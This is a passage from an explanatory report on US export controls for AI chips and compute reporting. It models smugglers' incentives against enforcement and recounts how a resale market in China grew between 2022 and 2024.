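# Enforcement of AI chip export controls and compute reporting under fluctuating demand

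## What is controlled, what is reported, and who enforces it

Since 7 October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides who gets a licence and investigates breaches under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The US government has also at times required or proposed *compute reporting*, which means that companies must tell it about large holdings or uses of computing power.

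The rules have changed several times since 2022. Demand for chips, the profit from smuggling them and enforcers' resources have also changed, but not in step. BIS can tighten a rule without enforcing it any harder, or bring more cases while smuggling grows even faster. Smuggling can also fall simply because Chinese buyers have found a legal supply. The strictness of the rules, the effort spent enforcing them and the volume of smuggling therefore need to be measured separately, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

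### The chips, and why China is the main restricted market

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the best-known seller is the US company Nvidia. Large AI models need many of these chips working together. An AI server is a computer that holds several of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Nvidia, for example, lists servers with four or eight of its H100 chips. Data centres link hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster.

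In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified singling out China by arguing that its government wants advanced chips to overtake the United States militarily, and that large AI models could help design weapons of mass destruction, run autonomous weapons and speed up military planning. BIS also cited surveillance and repression. Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes face similar restrictions, but none of them has an AI industry that would buy chips on China's scale.

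BIS also judged that chips this powerful are extremely hard to make without American technology, software or tools. Chinese companies therefore cannot easily replace the chips they are barred from buying. This dependence also allows the controls to apply abroad, because they cover foreign-made chips that are the "direct product" of certain US technology. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100, and an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States is still subject to US export law.

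### How BIS measures a chip

The rules do not name products. They set a threshold in *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The formula, in the text of the control list that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected in February of that year, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can in theory perform each second, in trillions. Industry counts each such step as two operations, hence the 2, and so the first two terms together are usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet.

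The datasheet needs some care. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the main version of the H100. As the cloud company Spheron explains in its guide to the chip, that speed depends on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut the figure is 989 trillion. BIS counts only the figure without it, so for the H100

TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824.

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. This makes almost no difference for the H100, because the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so speed multiplied by bit length is nearly the same.

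The basic threshold is a TPP of 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its "performance density" is at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Without this density test, a buyer could use many small, dense chips in place of a few large ones. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those for video games, are subject only to the 4,800 threshold.

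TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance, not how fast it can fetch data from memory, which matters as much for some AI work. Estimates of smuggling usually have the same limitation, since they often convert different chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed.

### How a server reaches its user

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which a finished chip can reach a customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete machines from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Still others go through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors seldom deal with the final customer and instead sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

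The server ends up in a data centre, whose operator may use it or rent it out. A renter in another country can then use the chips without importing them. This is called *remote access*, and a separate BIS rule has covered it since November 2026.

*Diversion* means sending a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or authorised. It can happen at any of these handovers. Nvidia may know a lot about a cloud company that orders ten thousand chips directly, but nothing about the customer of a reseller that bought forty from a distributor.

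### Licences, and what a seller has to know

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export from the United States, or to re-export from one foreign country to another. Whether a seller needs one depends on the chip, the destination and the customer. Chips above the threshold have needed a licence for China since October 2022. BIS has repeatedly changed the list of other destinations that require one, and since November 2026 the list has included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as BIS reminded them in guidance of May 2026 (Bureau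 of Industry and Security, 2026).

For most sales of these chips to China, BIS applies a *presumption of denial*, which means it refuses the application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review, which presumes neither approval nor denial, for certain earlier-generation chips, subject to conditions.

The *Entity List* names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses these licences, though how often it does so has varied. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under the Biden administration, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The Trump administration drew up this comparison, which sets a whole presidential term against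 nine months, but the 2,100 approvals still show that listing is not in itself a ban.

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence has broken the rules, regardless of what it believed about them. The case is harder when a company sells to a permitted customer who then sends the chip on. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a later reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

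The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" broadly. The term includes awareness that something is highly probable, as the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Under BIS's official definitions, officials may also infer knowledge from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". So when a seller meets a red flag, such as a buyer with no history in computing or a freight company listed as the final user, it has to ask questions. It cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to discuss what the customer wants the chips for.

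The standard doesn't hold manufacturers liable for what buyers several sales away do, but it does punish those who deliberately ignore signs of diversion. A seller whose immediate customer looks respectable still has little legal reason to find out where the servers go next, and diversion often happens at that next step.

### From a site visit to a prison sentence

BIS looks for diversion mainly through *end-use checks*, in which officials visit to confirm who has an exported item and how they use it. A pre-licence check, done before shipment, tests whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification, which is far more common, tests whether the goods are where they should be. Inspectors of AI servers can compare serial numbers with the records, if good records exist. Avellar and Grunewald note that licence applications and export filings show what a customer has received over time,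 not what should be in the building today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log.

Officers at a port can *detain* a shipment while they work out whether it needs a licence. They may then release it, or the government may *seize* it and take possession of the goods. BIS can send a *warning letter* when it believes a company has broken the rules but does not think the case merits a penalty. A *civil penalty* is a fine that BIS imposes without a criminal trial. The legal maximum applies to each violation, so a long series of shipments can lead to a large fine. BIS can also issue a *denial order*, which bars a person or company from trading in goods under US export control.

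*Criminal charges* are for deliberate conduct, and individuals can go to prison. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over servers made by Super Micro, and each faces up to 20 years if convicted. Tallies of enforcement actions can mislead when they combine indictments with warning letters, because each counts as one action.

### Who does what

BIS has licensing officers, criminal investigators and a small corps of *export control officers* at US embassies and consulates, who carried out about 88 percent of end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. BIS cannot prosecute anyone, so the Justice Department brings criminal charges and asks foreign governments to extradite suspects. The two often work on the same case at once, with BIS handling the civil side and the Justice Department the criminal side, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip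 Ecosystem*. It lists end-use checks, cargo detentions and whistleblowers among the ways cases begin.

Within the Department of Homeland Security, Customs and Border Protection inspects cargo at ports and airports, and Homeland Security Investigations pursues smuggling networks, often jointly with BIS agents. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter files an electronic declaration listing the goods, the recipient and either the licence or a certification that none is needed. Customs officers and BIS can both consult this declaration.

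The exporter writes that declaration, so a smuggler can lie in it. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, members of a smuggling network allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels on AI chips with an invented brand's and described the goods as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". An official searching the filings for GPUs would have missed the shipments.

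Sellers do much of the screening because only they deal with every customer. BIS expects them to check who owns a buyer, whether the buyer has a plausible use for the chips, and whether the party paying for them is also the one receiving them. This screening costs the government little, but it relies on companies to turn down revenue because of a suspicion.

Once a server is abroad, the United States depends on other governments to help enforce its export controls. US law still applies to the server, and BIS can fine a foreign reseller without another government's consent, though collecting from a firm with no American assets may be harder. But US officials have no police power abroad. An export control officer in Singapore or Malaysia cannot force open a warehouse, demand a company's books or seize a server, and the Justice Department cannot arrest a suspect there. Avellar and Grunewald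 conclude that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation agreements, since it requires access to company records and possibly on-site inspections. The host government enforces its own laws, which may not forbid what US law forbids.

The United States does have leverage through future supply. BIS can put an uncooperative company on the Entity List. According to Katten, it also considers how well each government cooperates when it reviews licences for the five countries it added in November 2026. This pressure is strong when chips are scarce and a country wants to build data centres, but weaker when buyers have other suppliers.

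### Three kinds of compute reporting

Inspectors need to know what they should find, and companies hold most of that information. Governments have asked for it in three forms, each providing different information.

Under *cluster* reporting, the owner or operator of a large computing installation tells the government where it is, how much computing power it contains and perhaps who owns it. Malaysia was moving towards such a requirement in November 2026, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

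In *training-run* reporting, a developer tells the government when it uses, or plans to use, more than a set amount of computation to train a model. This is meant to give officials early notice of powerful AI systems. A report could be complete and truthful without revealing how the developer got its chips. A US executive order of October 2023 called for reports on both clusters and training runs.

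Reporting on *exports and customers* concerns who gets the chips, and the duty usually falls on the seller. Exporters who ship to American-owned data centres in the five newly added countries need no licence but must report to BIS every month. Chip factories must report to BIS every quarter on some chip designers, because a designer might understate a chip's performance to keep it below the threshold.

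Export reports and cluster reports are most useful for catching smugglers when officials compare them. If a seller reports delivering 1,000 chips to a data centre in Johor and the operator reports having 400, an export control officer knows where to investigate. Without the operator's report, the export record shows only a completed sale to a permitted customer. Buyers of smuggled chips in China don't report to Washington, so officials have to find any mismatch in the countries the chips pass through.

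## How demand and enforcement change the profit from smuggling

Resellers divert AI servers to China because the servers sell for more there. Whether this is worth the risk depends on the price gap, the chance of being caught and the punishment. Rising demand and tougher enforcement can both raise the Chinese price, but rising demand increases the number of chips that arrive, while tougher enforcement reduces it.

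### The smuggler's calculation

Suppose a smuggler buys a server abroad for C and spends t on handling, which covers shell companies, false paperwork, freight and bribes. The server sells in China for P. With probability q, the authorities catch the shipment, and the smuggler loses the server and pays a fine F. The expected profit, meaning the average over many such shipments, is

(1 − q)P − C − t − qF.

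The smuggler pays C and t either way but receives P only if the server arrives. Smuggling therefore pays as long as

q < (P − C − t) / (P + F).

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*. If C is 100, every other amount is a percentage of the legal purchase price. With t at 10 and F at 100, the break-even risk is 40/250, or 16 percent, at a resale price of 150, and 110/320, or about 34 percent, at a resale price of 220. Catching one shipment in six makes smuggling unprofitable at the lower price, but enforcers have to catch more than one in three at the higher price.

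Reported prices have covered more than this range. In mid-2025, an eight-chip server cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). By November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking five to six times the US price for a newer model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. At five times the US price, the break-even risk is 65 percent.

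The handling cost is much less certain. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated it for two hypothetical schemes. In the first, shell companies each buy about 100 chips a year from distributors, and smuggling adds 25 percent to the cost of a chip. In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts and each order about 8,000 chips a year. Smuggling then adds only 3 percent, because the cost of running each front is spread over more chips. Both estimates have very wide ranges (0.4 to 2,400 percent for the shell companies), so a t of 10 is only a plausible middle value.

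Grunewald and Aird also guessed that smugglers would lose about 2 percent of the chips to inspection, damage and theft. If q were 2 percent, a smuggler in the model would break even at a resale price of 114, well below 150. The risk can't be inferred from the resale premium alone, because smugglers may have thought the risk was much higher, or too few of them may have been able to get servers to compete the price down.

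Enforcers can also raise t. Avellar and Grunewald concede that smugglers could evade any single method of verifying where chips are, but argue that each method makes smuggling more expensive and difficult, and that the effects add up. If t rises from 10 to 20, the break-even risk at a price of 150 falls from 16 to 12 percent, even if enforcers catch no more shipments.

### Detection and punishment

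The model is a version of the economic theory of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and other influences such as what people could earn legally.

Becker also compared raising the probability of being caught with raising the punishment. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. Since investigators cost money and fines do not, a government could save money by catching few people and punishing them severely. Offenders who like taking risks respond more to the probability of being caught, and Becker thought this fitted the evidence on serious crime in the United States.

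Doubling the chance of capture deters server smugglers more than doubling the fine, even if they are indifferent to risk, because those who are caught lose the goods as well as paying the fine. At a price of 150 and a 10 percent chance of capture, the expected profit is 15. Doubling the fine cuts that profit to 5, while doubling the chance of capture turns it into an expected loss of 10.

Large fines also deter only smugglers who can pay them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calculated that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. The two largest orders it cites from that year were worth $120 million and $103 million, so the legal maximum can exceed the value of the goods. But a shell company may have no assets. If F is effectively zero, the break-even risk rises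 to 27 percent at a price of 150 and to 50 percent at 220.

Prison can deter people who have no money to seize, but the fine it is equivalent to varies from person to person. Becker calculated the cost of a sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on freedom. By that measure, a prison term costs a well-paid executive at an American server company far more than it costs a low-paid freight agent, and it costs nothing to an intermediary whom US authorities can never arrest.

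The formula assumes that the authorities intercept the server in transit. If they discover the sale only afterwards, the smuggler has already received P and loses only F, so smuggling pays while q is below (P − C − t)/F. At a price of 150, this threshold is 40 percent. At 220 it exceeds 100 percent, so a fine of 100 would not deter the smuggler even if it were certain. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* notes that classic deterrence theory includes the speed of punishment as well as its likelihood and severity. A smuggler's company may also have closed by the time the penalty is imposed.

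### How enforcement can raise smugglers' revenue

If many smugglers compete, the resale price settles where they just break even:

P = (C + t + qF) / (1 − q).

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, derived this price for illegal drugs. When enforcers catch more shipments, costs rise and sellers pass them on. Buyers then purchase less, and how much less depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in quantity for each 1 percent rise in price. Demand is inelastic if the elasticity lies between 0 and −1, and elastic if it is beyond −1, such as −1.5. For small changes, Becker and colleagues show that

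percentage change in revenue = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in cost.

When demand is inelastic, enforcement that raises the price also raises smugglers' total revenue. The table starts with 1,000 servers sold at 150. Enforcers then raise the risk from 16 to 21 percent, which lifts the break-even price 10 percent, to 165.

| | Before | After, elasticity −0.5 | After, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
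| Resale price | 150 | 165 | 165 |
| Servers sold in China | 1,000 | 950 | 850 |
| Smugglers' revenue | 150,000 | 156,750 | 140,250 |
| Servers dispatched | 1,190 | 1,199 | 1,073 |
| Servers intercepted | 190 | 249 | 223 |

Fewer servers reach China in both cases, but with inelastic demand smugglers take in 4.5 percent more money. They also dispatch slightly more servers, because they have to replace those they lose. Interceptions rise by 31 percent, while sales fall by only 5 percent. Smugglers who get through earn 55 on each server instead of 40.

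Becker and colleagues used this result to argue against many prohibitions. If demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement draws more resources into the illegal trade, so enforcement is worthwhile only if consumption does great harm. With an elasticity of about −0.5, their central estimate for drugs, the harm would have to be more than twice the value users place on the drug.

That conclusion does not apply well to export controls. The US government wants to deny the chips to Chinese users, so it has little reason to count their benefit as a gain or the smugglers' expenses as a loss. Higher revenue can still make enforcement harder, because smugglers can spend it on better concealment. CNAS estimated likely profits of $140 million from just three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

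Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for smuggled chips, and researchers disagree even about the figure for AI computing in general. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes a value between −0.2 and −0.7, on the grounds that computing is a small part of the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects demand for running AI models to be elastic, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Both papers assume the elasticity rather than measure it. Demand for smuggled servers is probably more elastic than demand for computing as a whole, since buyers who give up on smuggled chips can often get computing power some other way.

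### How a surge in smuggling swamps a fixed staff

So far q has been a fixed number, but it also depends on how many shipments smugglers send. If investigators can pursue K cases a year and smugglers send N shipments, the risk per shipment, q, is K/N. If shipments double, the risk halves. The lower risk makes smuggling more attractive, which brings in more shipments and lowers the risk again.

The agency cannot quickly raise K to match. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, point out that enforcement bodies rely mainly on trained people and cannot add them at short notice. Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, writes that governments spend more on enforcement when crime rises, but thinks they do so slowly.

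The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post by the drug-policy scholar Mark Kleiman, illustrates the problem using an example with two people. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If only one person breaks the rule, that person is certain to lose $15, so obeying is cheaper. If both break it, each has a 50% chance of being punished and loses $7.50 on average, so breaking it is cheaper. Each does best by copying the other. If the authority could punish two people, both would obey and it would never have to punish anyone.

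Chip smuggling could work the same way. Suppose that investigators can pursue 20 cases a year and the resale price is 150, so the break-even risk is 16 percent. Committed smugglers send 50 shipments whatever the risk, and opportunists would send another 250 if they expected a profit. If the opportunists stay out, the risk is 20/50, or 40 percent, so they would expect a loss from joining. If they all join, the risk falls to 20/300, or 7 percent, and they can expect a profit. Either situation can sustain itself, so the market has a low-smuggling and a high-smuggling *equilibrium*. The tipping point between them is 125 shipments, where the risk is 16 percent.

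If strong demand pushes the price to 220, the break-even risk rises to 34 percent and the tipping point falls to about 58 shipments. Nine shipments beyond the original 50 would then be enough to start a rush, even though the agency's staff and effort have not changed.

Reversing a rush takes far more effort than preventing one. At a price of 150, investigators would need to pursue more than 48 cases a year to make 300 shipments unprofitable. If only the 50 committed shipments remained, 9 cases would be enough to keep the opportunists out. A temporary increase in staff can therefore have a lasting effect if it is large enough to pass the tipping point. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016), a study funded by the tobacco company Altria, also concludes that enforcement has more impact before an illegal market has grown.

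Some forces work against swamping. The resale price falls as more servers arrive. With 300 shipments and a 7 percent risk, smugglers break even at a price of 125, and some will leave if the price drops below that. Smugglers may also compete for the same suppliers and routes, much as the offenders in *To catch a thief* (Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das, 2026) crowd one another out of a limited stock of criminal opportunities. K also need not stay fixed, because one investigation of a large network can expose many shipments at once.

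Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, stress that which equilibrium occurs depends on whether potential offenders find the threat of punishment credible. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether they do. A sudden increase in chip smuggling would fit both the swamping model and a simple jump in demand.

### Telling a demand shock from an enforcement shock

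When Chinese buyers want more chips, they bid up the price, which makes more shipments worthwhile. Tougher enforcement also raises the price, because it increases smugglers' costs, but buyers then purchase fewer chips. An observer needs to know how many chips are sold, as well as the price, to tell these two changes apart.

| What changes | Resale price | Quantity smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises | Up | Up |
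| Demand falls | Down | Down |
| Enforcement gets tougher | Up | Down |
| Enforcement eases | Down | Up |

In practice, demand and enforcement can change at the same time. In early 2026 the Chinese price of Nvidia's B300 server nearly doubled. Industry sources attributed the rise to a smuggling crackdown and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). Either would raise the price, but if both contributed, the quantity smuggled could have risen or fallen, depending on which effect was stronger. The US price of the same server also rose, by about 10 percent, so part of the increase in China was unrelated to smuggling.

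Data on quantity are much worse than data on price. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide for anyone to detect a 5 percent fall in sales, like the one in the inelastic case above.

In addition, higher demand raises the price only while smugglers have trouble getting more servers. If they could buy as many as they liked at the same cost, competition would hold the price at the break-even level, and higher demand would increase only the quantity smuggled. Swamping complicates the test further. If a surge in demand cuts the risk per shipment from 20 to 10 percent, the break-even price falls from 163 to 133. Once enough new smugglers have entered, the price could end up lower and the quantity higher, as if the government had eased enforcement.

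### Legal substitutes

Demand for smuggled chips depends heavily on what Chinese companies can buy legally. In 2023 they could still buy the A800 and H800, versions of Nvidia's best chips that it made with slower chip-to-chip connections to comply with US rules. Grunewald and Aird guessed that there would be almost no smuggling of the full versions if Nvidia could supply enough A800s and H800s. A licence that lets Nvidia sell a good chip in China can therefore reduce both the price and the quantity of smuggled chips, even if enforcement doesn't change.

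A stricter rule can increase demand for smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware reported that black-market demand for Nvidia's B200 rose sharply after the United States banned sales of the less powerful H20 to China in April 2025, then eased when Nvidia said that H20 licences were coming. An unchanged rule can also create demand for smuggling over time, because the gap between the best chips and those that can be sold legally widens as the best chips improve.

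Chinese-made chips are another substitute, but they have been a weak one for training large models. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, and two of them used Chinese chips. The quality and supply of Chinese chips affect demand for smuggled ones, and so does political pressure. Thubron notes in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that Beijing has steered companies away from Nvidia. When a company switches for political reasons, demand for smuggled chips falls at every price.

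The Standard reported that some buyers priced out of B300 servers in 2026 looked into renting instead. Remote access to chips abroad involves no smuggling, but a banned server rented inside China must first have been smuggled in.

### Misjudged risks and buyers who ignore price

Smugglers act on the risk they believe they face, which may differ from the true risk. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) describes deterrence as a response to people's own estimates of the chance of punishment. Their experience of being punished partly shapes those estimates. An intermediary who has sent ten shipments without trouble may put the risk at 5 percent when it is 20 percent. At a price of 150, the intermediary expects to make 27.50 per shipment but will lose 10 on average, and may not find out until the authorities seize a server.

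Conversely, one well-publicised arrest can frighten many intermediaries even though investigators are no more likely to catch them than before. Sources told Reuters that B300 servers became scarce after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026. Fear may explain part of the shortage, but the case may also have shut down a supply route. If fear was the main cause, the shortage could ease as intermediaries see others get away with smuggling.

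Some buyers may hardly respond to price. Procurement records of Chinese public institutions show orders for banned Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, though they don't prove that the state organises smuggling. An institution with a government budget and an urgent need may pay almost any price. If such buyers account for 30 percent of purchases and buy the same amount at any price, and the rest have an elasticity of −1.5, the market's overall elasticity is −1.05. As the price rises, private companies drop out, so the insensitive buyers make up a larger share of purchases and demand becomes less elastic.

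Enforcement that raises the price of smuggled chips would therefore price out start-ups first and state-backed laboratories last. The US government justifies the controls mainly on military grounds, but the number of smuggled chips could fall while the buyers it worries about most continue to get them.

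## The first controls and the growth of a resale market, October 2022 to early 2025

In late August 2022, the US government notified Nvidia and AMD of limits on their exports, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. On 7 October, BIS issued a general export rule for China. It tightened the rule over the next two years, while resellers in Shenzhen and Beijing built a business selling the restricted chips.

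### The 2022 threshold and the chips designed around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied the new control only to chips that met two conditions. A chip had to reach the processing threshold of 4,800, which BIS still uses, and be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory.

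Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting. Slow links cause much less delay in small jobs that use few chips.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI training, barely met both parts of the test. Nvidia cut the chip's link speed by a third, kept its arithmetic speed, and sold it in China as the A800. It later did the same to the H100 to make the H800.

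| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Controlled from October 2022? | Controlled under the October 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |

The first rule therefore hampered supercomputers and other large installations but did not limit the speed of the individual processors Chinese companies could buy, as Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out. Intel similarly adapted its Gaudi 2 chip. Chinese technology companies ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's adapted chips, according to Grunewald and Aird.

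BIS dropped the link-speed test on 17 October 2023 as part of a package of changes (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Processing performance alone was now enough to bring a chip under control, so the A800 and H800 were covered even though the 4,800 threshold had not changed. BIS added the performance-density test to prevent another workaround.

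It also created a lower band for chips just under the main limits. A chip could fall into this band in two ways, one of which was to have a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, according to Export Compliance Daily. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending such a chip to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the new criteria covered many more products, including fast gaming chips and slower data-centre chips that are not needed to train the most advanced models.

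BIS also extended the presumption of denial to Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, and required licences for shipments to companies headquartered in any of these places and to their subsidiaries anywhere. For some other countries, not including Singapore or Malaysia, it required a licence but presumed approval, mainly so that it could see shipments that might be sent on elsewhere.

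The new rule gave smugglers more products to sell and removed their main legal competitor. A Chinese start-up that would have ordered H800s in September 2023 had to choose by the end of the year between buying weaker chips, renting chips and buying from a reseller. As a result, Nvidia lost hundreds of thousands of orders worth at least $5 billion in total, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024). The research organisation Epoch AI also concludes that the October 2023 rule increased the incentive to smuggle.

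### Little smuggling in 2023, and more expected

Most observers in 2023 thought the trade in banned chips was small. Reuters had already found vendors in China profiting from it while the H800 was still legal, TechPowerUp reported. The Commerce Department replied that the underground market was "not a surprise" and that its controls had still substantially affected the supply of high-end chips.

Grunewald and Aird published their study two weeks before BIS tightened the rule. They guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, with a plausible range of 25 to 5,000. A single leading AI laboratory had tens of thousands at the time. They expected smuggling to grow, partly because China might pay more for chips as AI systems became more useful. According to Epoch AI, CNAS took a similar view in an analysis from late 2023.

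The forecast of growth proved right, and it came before the loss of the A800 and H800 strengthened the case for it. The low figure for 2023 is harder to check. Reporters looked much more closely in 2024, so some of the apparent growth may be trade that nobody had counted before.

### What reporters found in 2024

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. Most took advance orders and promised delivery within weeks, and some offered a three-year guarantee that did not involve Nvidia. The reporters also spoke to buyers and examined transaction records and customs filings, which is stronger evidence than advertisements alone, since a seller may not have the goods.

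Resellers typically asked $22,500 for an A100 that normally cost about $10,000, and $32,400 for an H100 that normally cost about $25,000. The premium was much larger for the older chip, at 125 percent against 30 percent. With the same handling cost and fine as in the earlier examples, smuggling an A100 would be profitable as long as the risk of losing it stayed below about 35 percent. For an H100, the limit would be less than 9 percent. At those prices, modest enforcement might have made smuggling H100s unprofitable, if sellers' costs were similar to those in the model.

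Sellers told the Journal that prices had more than halved since the summer of 2023, which would put the earlier price of an H100 above $64,800. MIT Technology Review (2025) reported a peak of 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000, which is less than the Journal's price after the fall. Both accounts draw on people in the trade, but they can't both be accurate about the same market, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

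The sellers attributed the drop to steadier supply and less panic buying. Steadier supply means more smuggling, while a fall in panic buying means less. Since many of the same sellers described regular monthly deliveries, better supply probably explains a good part of the drop. If so, the stricter rule of October 2023 did not stop resellers from finding chips, even though it gave more buyers a reason to come to them.

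Orders ranged from a handful of chips to thousands. At the low end, a 26-year-old student carried six chips from Singapore in a suitcase and earned $100 for each. The student broke no Singaporean law. The broker who arranged the trip, known as "Brother Jiang", helped customers who had set up companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan. He told the Journal, "We don't do big orders. That would be too conspicuous."

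Others were less cautious. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by the New York Times reporters Swanson and Fu, quotes a vendor in Shenzhen's electronics market who said companies came to order 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another trader described a $103 million delivery from Hong Kong of servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Information reported a similar order, $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

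Both large deals work out to around $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The sellers in the Journal's report asked for more than $300,000 for an eight-chip server, or about $37,500 per chip. Bulk buyers apparently got no discount, perhaps because few smugglers could fill such large orders or because the price included networking equipment and delivery.

The evidence for the $103 million deal is photographs and a message that the trader showed to the reporters. Traders have reasons to exaggerate, and Swanson and Fu say the scale of the whole trade is unclear. Purchasing records are firmer evidence. C4ADS (2024), a Washington non-profit that worked with the Times, searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since October 2022. The Journal separately searched such documents and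 found Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the main buyers.

Any A100s in those records might have entered China legally before the ban, but the Journal found H100s among the purchases, and Nvidia began selling those only after the controls took effect. Some Chinese institutions were therefore certainly buying smuggled chips. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) still listed acquisitions by universities among the active routes.

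Smugglers had little to hide in their customs paperwork. Filings for two deliveries to a Shenzhen merchant in March 2024 listed 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and 40 from Taiwan without naming the model. The merchant told the Journal that they were A100s. Smugglers could also get chips from ordinary surpluses, because server makers often order more than they need in case demand rises or production goes wrong.

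### Enforcement with Russia first

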